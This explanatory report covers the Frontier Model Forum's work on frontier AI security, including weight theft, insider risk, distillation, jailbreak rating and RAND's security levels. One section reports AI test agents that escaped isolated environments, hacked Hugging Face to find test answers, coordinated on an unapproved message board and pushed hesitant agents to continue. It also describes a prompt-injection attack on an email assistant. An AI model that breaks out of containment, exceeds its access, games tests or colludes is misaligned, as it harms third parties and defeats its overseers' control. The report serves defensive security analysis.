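# The Frontier Model Forum's work on securing frontier AI systems

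## What the Forum is and what its security work covers

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit industry body in which six American technology companies work together on the safety and security of the most advanced AI models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023. In their joint announcement, published on Google's blog as *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised technical evaluations, benchmarks and a public library of solutions for the wider industry. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, when the Forum described itself as the only industry-supported body devoted to the safety of such models. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026 (the written testimony is Meserole (2026), *The AI Security Landscape*). The Forum still had the same six members then and has announced no change since.

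To join the Forum, a company needs a frontier model or the means to build one. Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year, so a developer can trail the leader by some months and still qualify. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, a candidate must also publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, publish guidelines for handling them, show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and support the Forum's work financially for at least three years. The Forum also looks for a "proven commitment to AI safety and security" in general terms, but none of its criteria sets a level of security that the candidate's own systems must reach.

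The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce (charities fall under 501(c)(3)). Its members fund it through fees, and a board of their representatives oversees it. US law allows a 501(c)(6) body to lobby for its industry, so the Forum's policy against lobbying is its own choice. In practice, its policy work is not always clearly distinct from lobbying. The Forum answers requests for comment from US agencies. Meserole told the subcommittee that he would refrain from advocating specific policy measures, but then advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing threat information, one of which the Forum runs, rather than create new ones.

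The Forum has three mandates, and its security work falls under all of them:

- It identifies best practices and supports the development of standards, mostly through issue briefs, which are short guidance papers that bind nobody.
- It tries to advance the science of AI safety and security. By June 2026, according to Meserole, it had allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations.
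- It helps companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. Since March 2025 the members have also had a confidential agreement among themselves, under which, as Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* explains, they can exchange warnings about threats and dangerous capabilities.

Three of the members apparently want something firmer alongside this. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which relays a report by the news site The Information, the three companies hope to launch a separate body by early 2027. It would be modelled on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has yet said what enforcement powers it would have.

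### Three ways to lose control of a model

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts until the model's predictions are good. Running the model means doing arithmetic on a user's input with those numbers. Training is enormously expensive, but it produces a set of files. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary consumer drive. Anyone who copies the files and has enough chips can run the model without its owner's involvement.

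Bellwick, an invented company, has trained a model of this kind. It keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet, so customers send text and get text back. Bellwick could lose control in three quite different ways.

Someone may steal the weights, such as an intruder who obtains an administrator's credentials or an engineer who copies the files before leaving for another employer. The thief then has a model with all its capabilities but without the filters that run on Bellwick's servers, and can use further training to remove the refusals that Bellwick trained in. Bellwick cannot see what the thief does with the copy or switch it off. Changing the passwords afterwards can help prevent another theft but does not affect the stolen copy.

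The engineer is an example of insider risk, the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or damages a model, on purpose or by mistake. Mistakes are included because they can do just as much harm. In its first security brief, *Foundational Security Practices*, the Forum asks companies to limit the harm from "negligent or malicious" insiders. A researcher who puts the weights on a badly protected server to run a quick test is negligent. Insiders with legitimate access may also be able to tamper with the weights without taking them.

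A customer with an ordinary account may find a wording that makes Bellwick's model write a working attack, even though the company trained it to refuse to help with break-ins. That wording is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* defines the term slightly more narrowly, covering only "reproducible techniques", so a fluke that nobody can repeat would not count. The weights never leave Bellwick's servers in this case, so the company can still close the account, search its logs for other people using the same jailbreak, and adjust its filters, though by then the wording may have spread widely online.

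A rival may copy the model's abilities by opening thousands of accounts, asking a few million well-chosen questions and training its own model on the answers. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation, and developers have many legitimate uses for it, such as making a small, cheap version of their own large model. It becomes adversarial distillation when someone uses it to copy another company's model without permission. Unlike a stolen model, the copy is only approximate. Meserole told the subcommittee that the "student" model picks up the capabilities of its "teacher" without the safeguards.

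The defences against these hardly overlap. Encryption and strict access rules make the weights harder to steal, but they don't stop a customer from misusing the model through prompts. A filter that checks each conversation for dangerous content may catch a jailbreak but will probably miss distillation, because each of the distiller's questions can be harmless on its own. To detect distillation, Bellwick has to look for patterns across accounts. Distillation can leave Bellwick almost as badly off as theft if the rival publishes the weights of its copy, because, as Meserole warned, malicious users of all kinds can then exploit the copied abilities with no safeguards to disrupt them.

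### AI Security and AI-Cyber

The Forum divides its security work between two workstreams with similar names. AI Security aims to protect AI systems from attack. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Security Workstream* describes its goal as developing practices for securing the environments in which companies train and deploy frontier models, by combining established cybersecurity with measures specific to AI. AI-Cyber aims to keep models from helping attackers. Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* lists its concerns as threat models, safety evaluations, mitigations, and thresholds for deciding when a model's hacking ability has become dangerous. At Bellwick, the people who guard the servers would follow AI Security, and the people who test whether the model could break into a hospital's network would follow AI-Cyber.

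The AI-Cyber work began inside the member companies. In August 2024 the Forum reported that it had started to convene a standing group of the staff who lead cyber threat modelling and evaluation. The workstream's page lists one publication, a February 2026 technical report on managing advanced cyber risks. In it, the Forum notes that every member has published a frontier AI framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. In these frameworks, each company states which capabilities would trigger closer scrutiny or extra safeguards.

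In practice, AI Security and AI-Cyber overlap, probably unavoidably. The better a model is at breaking into computers, the more a thief gains by stealing it, so the measurements relevant to AI-Cyber also bear on how well a company should guard its weights. Distillation raises the same problem, since a copied model may carry the original's hacking skills. The AI Security page also lists a brief called *AI for Cyber Defense*, although using models to protect other people's systems is different from protecting the models.

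The two overlap most plainly in jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an attack on an AI system, and a cyber jailbreak gets that system to help with attacks on other systems. In November 2026 the Forum released Version 1.0 of a framework for rating them. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, likened it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to grade software flaws.

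The framework combines scores in four categories: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Suppose Bellwick learns of two jailbreaks. One takes an expert an afternoon of trial and error and gets the model to describe an attack that is already in textbooks. The other is a paragraph that anyone can paste in, after which the model finds and exploits unknown flaws by itself. The second should score much higher on capability gain and ease of deployment. A company that only counted jailbreaks might fix the less serious one first. A common scale would also let Bellwick compare its findings with those of another developer that had seen a similar jailbreak.

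The Frontier Model Forum says it will keep testing whether different assessors arrive at similar ratings on the scale and whether the ratings track real differences in risk. Without agreement between assessors, the ratings would be of little use for comparing findings. The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. Executives from five member companies praised the framework in the announcement. No Meta executive was among them, and the Forum gave no reason. Anthropic had already published an early draft of its own jailbreak severity framework in July, after working on it with partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving defenders access to advanced cyber capabilities.

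### The publications, and two missing papers

Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, as it stood in September 2026, runs to 18 issue briefs and five technical reports on all subjects. With the November framework added, the items that deal mainly with security or cyber risk are these:

- **July 2024:** *Foundational Security Practices*, an issue brief that sets out a baseline, most of it ordinary cybersecurity
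- **November 2024:** *AI for Cyber Defense*, an issue brief
- **February 2026:** *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, the technical report from the AI-Cyber workstream
- **February 2026:** *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief
- **March 2026:** a response to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that had asked about the security of AI agents (models connected to tools so that they can carry out tasks on their own)
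- **May 2026:** *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, an issue brief in which the Frontier Model Forum separates three activities that people often confuse
- **June 2026:** *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief
- **June 2026:** Meserole's testimony to the House subcommittee
- **November 2026:** the *Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, Version 1.0

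The Forum has published its security briefs at an uneven pace. Almost nineteen months passed between the first brief on protecting AI systems and the next, on distillation, and in that time the Forum published four briefs on biological risks. Then three security briefs came out in under four months.

The Frontier Model Forum called its 2024 brief "the first in a series" and promised that later papers would cover specific practices for securing frontier models in greater depth. The briefs on distillation and on agents partly fulfil that promise. But the September 2026 list contains no paper devoted to protecting model weights or to insider risk, and none has appeared since. On both subjects, the Forum's main public guidance is still a handful of recommendations from July 2024. Of the three ways Bellwick could lose its model, the Forum has written at length about copying, has begun to grade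 jailbreaks, and has said least about theft, the only one that gives an attacker the whole model.

There are innocent explanations for the Forum's silence. Detailed advice on guarding weights could also help people trying to steal them, and the AI Security page mentions the need to manage information security risks while sharing. The Forum may also think there is less to add. Meserole argued in June 2026 that new AI capabilities do not require new security practices, and that every security team already knows many of the important controls. That seems right for passwords and patches, but it is a weaker reason for silence about insiders, where a company has to decide which of its researchers may access the weights and how closely to watch them.

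The members may also be discussing these subjects in private. The Forum reported in its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that its members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It did not say whether any of this concerned protecting weights.

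## The security practices the Forum recommends

The Frontier Model Forum based its July 2024 brief, *Foundational Security Practices*, on what its members had already published and on conversations with their security staff. The recommendations fall into six groups: basic principles, proactive testing, secure deployment, insider threat programmes, incident response and existing standards.

Four of the principles matter most for protecting weights:

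- Least privilege means giving each person and each program only the access that the work requires. It limits what an attacker gains from one stolen account and what a careless employee can break.
- Quorum-based access means that two or more privileged administrators must act together on a security-critical task, so no single administrator can do it alone, whether out of malice or by mistake.
- Separation of duties splits a process among several people or teams. The engineer who writes a change to the server software cannot also approve it, which makes fraud harder and errors easier to catch.
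- Zero trust means checking the user's identity and device continually, wherever the request comes from. An intruder who gets onto the office network gains little from being there.

The Forum also recommends defence in depth, which means layering controls so that the failure of one does not expose the whole system.

For proactive testing, the Forum suggests reviewing systems before launch and after major changes, simulating attacks on them, paying outside researchers for the flaws they find, and patching promptly. It also recommends compromise assessments, which look for signs that someone has already broken in.

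For deployment, the Forum recommends encrypting stored weights with a strong standard such as AES-256, and encrypting data in transit. This protects the weights if someone steals a backup disk or intercepts a transfer. But chips normally need the weights unencrypted to run the model, and the Forum does not address that stage. It also recommends backups, which guard against loss but give a thief more copies to steal. Where another company distributes the model, the Forum recommends that the licence extend the developer's security controls to that company.

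The Forum recommends writing procedures for spotting, escalating and recovering from security incidents, and testing them regularly. For other security practices, it points to existing standards such as ISO 27001 and the US government's Cybersecurity Framework. It also suggests independent audits, even where no law requires them.

The brief says almost nothing about how much security is enough. It does not specify how many people may have access to the weights, how quickly a company should notice a theft, or which attackers the defences should stop. RAND's security levels, by contrast, are defined by the attackers they should stop.

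### An engineer tries to copy the weights

Suppose an engineer at Bellwick, the invented company from the previous section, wants to take its two terabytes of weights to a competitor. Her credentials are valid, so defences against stolen passwords won't stop her.

1. She tries to open the files. If she works on the customer website, least privilege means that the system refuses, and the theft ends there. If her job is to make the model run faster, she may need some access, though Bellwick could let her run the model without letting her read the files.
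2. She requests a full copy. Under a quorum rule, a second administrator has to approve it. She needs a plausible reason, such as a test on a new cluster of machines, and a hurried colleague may well accept it.
3. She tries to move the copy to a machine she controls. Segmentation, which divides the network into zones with guarded boundaries, should block any direct route from the weights to the internet. A zero-trust check should refuse her own laptop even inside the office. Encryption does little at this point, because the system decrypts files for authorised users.
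4. She finds a way out and starts sending. At one gigabit per second the transfer takes about four and a half hours, and monitoring should flag it. Spread over three months, it comes to about 22 gigabytes a day, which could pass for ordinary research traffic. Labels on the files help here, because monitoring tools can then look for the weights themselves as well as for unusual volume.
5. Bellwick finds out. Its incident team closes her accounts, works out what she took and fixes the route she used, but cannot retrieve the copy.

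If an insider has an accomplice and both are privileged administrators, they can satisfy a two-person quorum by themselves. Separation of duties may still stop them if a different team controls the route out of the network. If the accomplice runs the monitoring, the pair can approve the copy and then ignore the alert. The only remaining controls are then the network boundary and the logs, and the logs help only if neither person can edit them. The Forum recommends logging but does not say who should be able to alter the logs.

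Bellwick could require three approvals, but that would slow down every legitimate job. Shortening the list of administrators may be better. Going from twenty administrators to five, for example, cuts the number of possible pairs of conspirators from 190 to ten.

### What the insider recommendations leave out

The 2024 brief has five recommendations on insiders. In full, the Forum asks companies to:

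- use least privilege and quorum-based controls to limit the harm that negligent or malicious insiders can do
- keep employees' credentials, permissions and access records accurate and up to date
- monitor user behaviour, log actions and detect anomalies
- label sensitive information
- train employees about insider threats, so that colleagues hold one another to account

These practices mostly concern people who already work at the company. The Forum doesn't discuss whom to hire or whom to trust with the weights. It doesn't recommend background checks or repeat checks as circumstances change, and it doesn't advise companies on what to do when someone comes under suspicion.

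US government practice goes further than the Forum's list. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) describes how agencies judge candidates for classified access against common guidelines, keep vetting them afterwards, and intervene when somebody seems to be heading towards a hostile or negligent act. Agencies also monitor activity on classified networks, the only one of these measures with a clear counterpart in the Forum's list. A company cannot run security clearances on its own, and employment law limits how far it can look into people's lives. But any employer can check references and ask about conflicts of interest, and the Forum's members may already do both.

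The Forum called its recommendations "a starting point" and warned that they might not apply to every firm in every situation. *Frontier Mitigations*, a technical report the Forum published the following year, in June 2025, covers measures such as training models to refuse dangerous requests, filtering conversations and verifying users. It expressly leaves out organisational security, risk governance and safety culture.

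### Agents and the email example

In comments to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation in March 2026, the Forum named four main concerns about AI agents (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). Agents may take unintended harmful actions or disclose sensitive data. Somebody may tamper with a model's training so that a hidden trigger later changes what the agent does. Companies may also configure agents unsafely, for instance without proper authentication.

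Prompt injection makes the first two much more likely. An attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The Forum told the Center that this problem was still unsolved and that guidance on giving agents access to tools had significant gaps.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the issue brief that followed in June, illustrates the problem with an email assistant. An attacker sends a message with hidden instructions to collect sensitive emails from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The assistant can carry out these instructions because it can read the message, search the inbox and send mail.

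A company can intervene at several layers. Developers can train the model to give a stranger's text less authority than the user's request. Guardrails around the model restrict which files and network addresses it can reach, or screen its inputs and outputs. The harness is the software that turns a model into an agent by managing its memory, running the steps in order and passing requests to tools. Every action goes through the harness, which makes it a good place to log and block actions. Its memory is also a weakness, since a planted instruction can stay there and take effect much later. The last layer is the tools, in this case the ability to read and send mail. A company can limit agents to tools it has vetted.

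The Forum distinguishes between deterministic and probabilistic controls across these layers. A deterministic control enforces a fixed rule whatever the model produces, such as blocking email to any address outside an approved list. A probabilistic control, such as a classifier that detects malicious emails, is usually right but can make mistakes. If an attacker sent a thousand varied malicious emails, a classifier that recognises 99% of them would still let through about ten, and one may be enough for the attack to succeed.

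The Forum advises against relying on detection alone and favours fixed limits enforced outside the agent's reasoning. It cites a design called CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a small program and tracks where each piece of data came from. This prevents text from a stranger from silently changing the commands. But fixed rules also block useful work, so the Forum suggests combining them with classifiers.

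A simple way to decide what to restrict is to check for the "lethal trifecta", a term the Forum takes from the programmer Simon Willison. It describes an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. The risk of data theft rises sharply when one agent combines all three, as the email assistant does. Its owner could let it process mail only from trusted senders, narrow its access to the inbox, or allow it to write only to approved recipients. Any of these would make theft less likely or less damaging. For riskier uses, the Forum raises the option of never letting one agent combine all three, a rule Meta proposed in 2025.

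The rule makes agents less useful. A sales team, for example, has little use for an assistant that ignores strangers. The rule is also designed to prevent data theft, so an attacker could still trick an agent that follows it into deleting the inbox. The Forum recommends asking a human to confirm irreversible actions like that, but concedes that people may approve these requests without reading them, and that nobody can review every output when many agents work in parallel.

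### When the insider is a model

The Forum mentions in the June brief that AI agents inside an organisation can pose insider threats. It defines insiders by their authorised access to an organisation or their understanding of it, and does not require them to be human.

Most US government definitions refer to a person, according to Pistillo and colleagues, so the programmes built on them may not cover models. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) approach the subject from personnel security. They argue that AI systems are like employees in that some are more trustworthy than others and outsiders can subvert them.

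In July 2026, a month after the Forum's brief, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It ran them as agents in an isolated environment and left some safeguards off to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents, without being told to, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

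METR, a research institute that investigated independently, found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days and about 1,200 exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had never approved (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). OpenAI found in its technical report that agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own models.

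Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that, as early as April, Claude models had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed environments, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The insider concept fits only part of the July incident. The agents began as insiders at OpenAI, because the company had given them a workspace and credentials for a shared internal service, but they were intruders at Hugging Face, where they had no legitimate access. A company that thinks of insider risk only as a danger to itself could overlook the harm its models do to others.

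Of the Forum's recommendations for human insiders, least privilege and segmentation carry over most easily to AI agents. OpenAI concluded that these controls and strong authentication were still vital, but that no company should assume any single control is fully robust. Many of its test workloads had shared one credential. OpenAI removed that credential from new workloads in early July, after the agents had caused an outage, but within days the agents found another way out. OpenAI is now putting two separate layers of network isolation around risky workloads. The 2024 brief already recommended layered controls and network boundaries, so the incident is better evidence of how OpenAI, a Forum member, applied the advice than of how good the advice is.

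Quorums and separation of duties work poorly when agents fill the roles. Both rely on people seldom colluding, but copies of one model share the same training and may fail in the same way. In July, one agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. When another agent posted a go-ahead, the first continued. Some agents refused to take part, but a company can hardly count on that. The second approval has to come from a human or from a fixed control that the agents cannot influence.

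Monitoring also applies here, though it has to work much faster. OpenAI already had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, although OpenAI made the estimate after learning what to look for.

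Human staff had also seen warning signs. One team noticed the agents' messages and forbidden internet access in late May. A month later, according to OpenAI, responders traced an alert to one of the tests, and the on-call staff said there was no need to stop it. The Forum had recommended prompt escalation in 2024 but had not said who should have the power to halt work. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It is also clarifying who may stop a run or approve its restart.

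Training employees to watch one another has no obvious equivalent for models, but vetting, which the Forum left out even for humans, may have one. Pistillo and colleagues propose testing a model adversarially in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and revoking its access if it shows disqualifying behaviour. They also want controls that prevent harm even if a model evades both the tests and the monitoring.

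The difficulty is that OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. An employer can check a candidate before granting access, but a developer can only measure a model's hacking ability by giving it tools, and often by removing safeguards. These conditions can affect how a model behaves. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold under the harness and standing instructions it uses for ChatGPT.

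Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, advises organisations to limit agents' permissions, issue short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly, and test emergency shutdowns. It also warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned in October that risks now emerge during development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. The Forum has no brief devoted to securing test environments, and its June brief concentrates on agents already working for users.

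## RAND's security levels and how well the companies are protected

How well a company should guard its weights depends on who might try to steal them, a question the Forum left open in its July 2024 brief. Two months earlier, RAND (2024), an American non-profit research institute, had published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report focused on that question.

RAND looked only at theft and left out tampering and misuse by customers. It listed 38 "attack vectors", or ways of getting at the weights. Many are familiar, such as guessing passwords or attacking outdated software. A few need the resources of a state, such as seizing the data centre by force. Some that sound exotic are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these in the real world.

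RAND then sorted attackers into five classes and defined a security level by each:

- **SL1** should stop amateurs, including experienced hackers who attack everyone at once and see what works.
- **SL2** should stop most professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target.
- **SL3** should stop criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.
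- **SL4** should stop most routine operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, which can each mount more than a hundred a year.
- **SL5** should stop most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 also has every control from SL1 to SL3. RAND makes weaker claims for the higher levels. It says a system at SL3 can "likely" stop the attackers it is designed for, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of those it is designed for. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5.

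### How the controls got their levels

RAND asked experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company with only basic defences. They scored the likelihood from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%). Controls against a method start at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 with that method.

Bribing an employee, for example, scored 1 for amateurs and opportunistic professionals but 4, a 60 to 80% chance, for the class that includes criminal syndicates. Defences against bribery therefore start at SL3. Getting an agent hired by the company scored 1 for criminals, 3 for routine state operations and 5 for top-priority ones, so defences against it start at SL4. Eight of the 38 methods are out of reach for criminals but feasible for states, and RAND suspected that many companies were not watching for them.

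The scores are rounded expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. It thanked 18 experts by name but did not list their employers, so readers cannot tell which of the Forum's members took part. It warned that not all the experts supported every conclusion. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed strongly about state attackers. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper levels are a compromise between these views, and a company could reasonably dispute individual controls.

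### The Forum's brief beside the benchmarks

RAND drew up a benchmark for each level, listing the minimum measures it would expect. These benchmarks include most of the controls in the Frontier Model Forum's brief, and usually specify a number, a deadline or a group of people for each.

| Control | 2024 brief | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Strong encryption for stored weights (such as AES-256) and for data in transit | 256-bit encryption of stored weights at SL2; at SL4, hardware that also protects them while the model runs |
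| Access to weights | Least privilege, with no numbers | At SL3, at most 50 people with direct access, on an isolated network, and 20 who can make copies |
| Joint approval | Two or more administrators for security-critical tasks | At SL3, two people for changes to sensitive code, and several, including a key executive, for a full copy of the weights |
| Insiders | Monitoring, labelling and training | At SL3, background checks on all staff, and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights |
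| Logs | Logging of users' actions | At SL2, logs that nobody can edit; at SL4, hardware enforces this |
| Updates | Vulnerability and patch management | At SL3, critical updates within two days on staff devices and seven on production systems |
| Testing | Simulated attacks, bug bounties, checks for past break-ins | At SL3, an elite outside team with the source code and employee credentials |
| Layers | Several, so that one failure does not expose the system | Two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4, eight at SL5 |
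| Limits on outgoing data | None | One of three options at SL3, compulsory at SL4 |

A company could follow everything in the brief and still be well short of SL3. Suppose one company gives 300 researchers access to its model weights because their work involves the weights, and a competitor gives access to 20. Both can say they apply least privilege, because the Forum gave no test for whether a company has applied it correctly.

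At SL3, Bellwick's dishonest engineer would have a harder time. She could reach the weights only through software designed to prevent copying, or in an environment that let very little data out. The one exception might be a sealed room with no outside connection and no personal devices, where she could open them as files. Several people, including someone like the chief information security officer, would have to approve her request for a full copy. If she and an accomplice got around that, they could not edit the logs afterwards. RAND also suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to touch, although many of its experts thought such decoys ineffective.

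The comparison is a little unfair to the Forum. Its brief is only a few pages long and covers more than theft, including recovery after a model is corrupted or lost. There is also a case against fixed levels. RAND noted that general cybersecurity frameworks had been moving away from them, and that a rigid checklist can distract a company from its own needs. It chose levels anyway because companies left to themselves can disagree wildly about how much security is enough, and that matters more when a failure would also harm the public. This argument fits the Forum's members well, since they have to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks.

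### Limits on outgoing data

The Forum says nothing about how fast data may leave the place where a company stores its weights, although their size is one of the few advantages a defender has. Slowing the connection from one gigabit per second to 10 megabits per second would increase the time needed to steal Bellwick's two terabytes of weights from a few hours to eighteen and a half days, giving the security team far more time to notice.

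RAND goes much further. At SL3, a company can stop authorised staff from copying the weights in three ways. It can restrict them to interfaces that its security team has certified as hard to abuse. It can let them run any code but cap the output, for instance at less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. Or it can put them in the sealed room. For Bellwick, the cap would be 20 gigabytes a year, and a thief who used the full allowance would need a century to copy all the weights.

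SL4 requires a limit on every network connection out of the protected area. Hardware has to enforce the limit, for example through low-capacity cables, since a skilled intruder may be able to change any software setting. RAND gives 5% a year as an example and says the figure needs more research. For Bellwick, 5% is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25 kilobits per second, less than half the speed of a late-1990s dial-up modem. At SL5, the company would train its models and do at least some of its research on a completely isolated network. No more than 50 gigabytes a month could leave that network by any route, and several people would have to approve each transfer.

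These limits offer less protection than they appear to, because a thief may not need all two terabytes. RAND notes that a model can still perform decently with only four bits per weight, which would shrink Bellwick's trillion weights to 500 gigabytes. A quarter of some models might also be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. The thief would then need only 125 gigabytes, which could be taken within the SL4 limit in 15 months, or within the SL5 allowance in two and a half if the thief could deceive the reviewers. RAND therefore advises companies to set limits as if their weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

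The SL4 limit would also affect Bellwick's customers. If an average answer takes up two kilobytes, 100 gigabytes a year allows about 137,000 answers a day, and only a tenth of that after RAND's adjustment. A popular service needs far more. Bellwick could keep copies of the model in many protected areas, each with its own limit, but a thief who got into all of them could take a different part of the model from each.

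RAND's experts argued heatedly over output limits. Some called them incredibly useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Judging by the arithmetic, limits seem to suit research, where a few people can manage on small outputs, much better than they suit a public service with millions of users.

### Ordinary practice and state attackers

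Meserole told Congress that new AI capabilities do not require new security practices. He wanted companies to strengthen and adapt familiar controls as AI advances, such as layered defences, access controls, penetration testing and continuous monitoring. He allowed that agents differ in one respect, because models and the software around them fail in ways that traditional security was never designed to handle.

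RAND's findings partly support him. Its experts overwhelmingly agreed that modern, well-run security infrastructure is important, and SL2 consists mainly of ordinary measures applied without gaps. RAND also generally advised companies to get one level working properly before investing in the next.

RAND had already judged, however, that off-the-shelf products and standard industry principles could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. One reason is that such states have large stocks of zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, so a company can install every update on the day it appears and still be vulnerable. This is why RAND asks for four and then eight independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail.

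RAND expected some of the work towards SL5 to take years, so if it is right, companies have to start early. Bellwick can tighten its password rules in a week, but it cannot move its training to an isolated building that quickly, and nobody makes some of the hardware it would need. For public services at SL5, RAND proposed sealed devices that would run a model but could not output its weights. It knew of no such device in 2024.

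The SL5 Task Force, a project at the Institute for Security and Technology, brings together about 50 people from AI companies, data centres, chip makers and government. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project aims to let American AI companies activate SL5 within three to six months of choosing to do so. The companies would have to prepare most of it beforehand, paying for sites and hardware before knowing whether they needed them. Without this preparation, the task force expects SL5 to arrive only after AI systems can automate AI research.

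Know-how, meaning the techniques and design ideas that make AI systems better, is also worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's approach to know-how, identifying 44 attack vectors and proposing five separate levels for protecting it. Limits on outgoing data would not protect know-how, because it can be conveyed in very little data. If Bellwick's researchers have found a better way to train models, an outsider might learn it from a few lines of code, a glimpse of a screen or a short conversation.

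Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend compartmentalisation, which means restricting each secret to people who need it and keeping the complete version in as few places as possible. This is similar to the least privilege in the Forum's brief, but stricter. It would probably also slow research more, because researchers often make progress by hearing what their colleagues have tried. At the top two levels, a company might need isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work and travel. Some of these measures could take years and require government support.

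Few companies would choose all this for commercial reasons. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that each further layer of protection costs much more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to society as a whole. It concludes that SL5 requires measures far beyond what private firms can provide, and that governments should help through shared infrastructure, co-funding or guaranteed purchases.

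Meserole's position therefore seems sound for criminals and careless staff but too optimistic about state attackers. The Forum could reduce the commercial disadvantage of adopting the higher security levels if all six members agreed to build the same protections by the same date, so that none would fall behind by going first. Such an agreement would belong in a brief on protecting weights, which the Forum has yet to publish.

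### How well OpenAI and Anthropic are protected

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), the newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, who said that both companies were at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect their systems, said on the record that they were "not even fully" at SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

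Anthropic objected that RAND made its assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a serious limitation, because an outsider can hardly see who is able to copy the weights or how a company monitors its staff. RAND also accepts that a company may reach the same goals by different means from those in its benchmarks. An outside rating could therefore be too low, or too high if some controls exist only on paper.

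Anthropic itself said in an August risk report, according to Faisal, that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It called sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using chains of new zero-days, "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It also said that no frontier developer met that standard and that it was investing heavily to meet it. These statements make the central claim, that neither company could reliably stop a capable state, much easier to believe than the exact rating.

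The press accounts describe SL3 as enough to stop criminals, so a company just below SL3 cannot count on stopping them. RAND's third class of attacker also includes disgruntled employees. A single gap, such as an extra copy of the weights on a badly protected server, can undo otherwise strong defences. One kind of gap was apparently common in 2024, when RAND noted that popular software for debugging and for studying how models work gives researchers full access to the weights. Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can say whether those companies still have this problem.

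In the same week, the US government disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries that could threaten widely used encryption. Anyone who stole the models behind those discoveries might be able to repeat them. That makes the models an obvious target for a top-priority state operation, the kind of attack that only SL5 is meant to stop.

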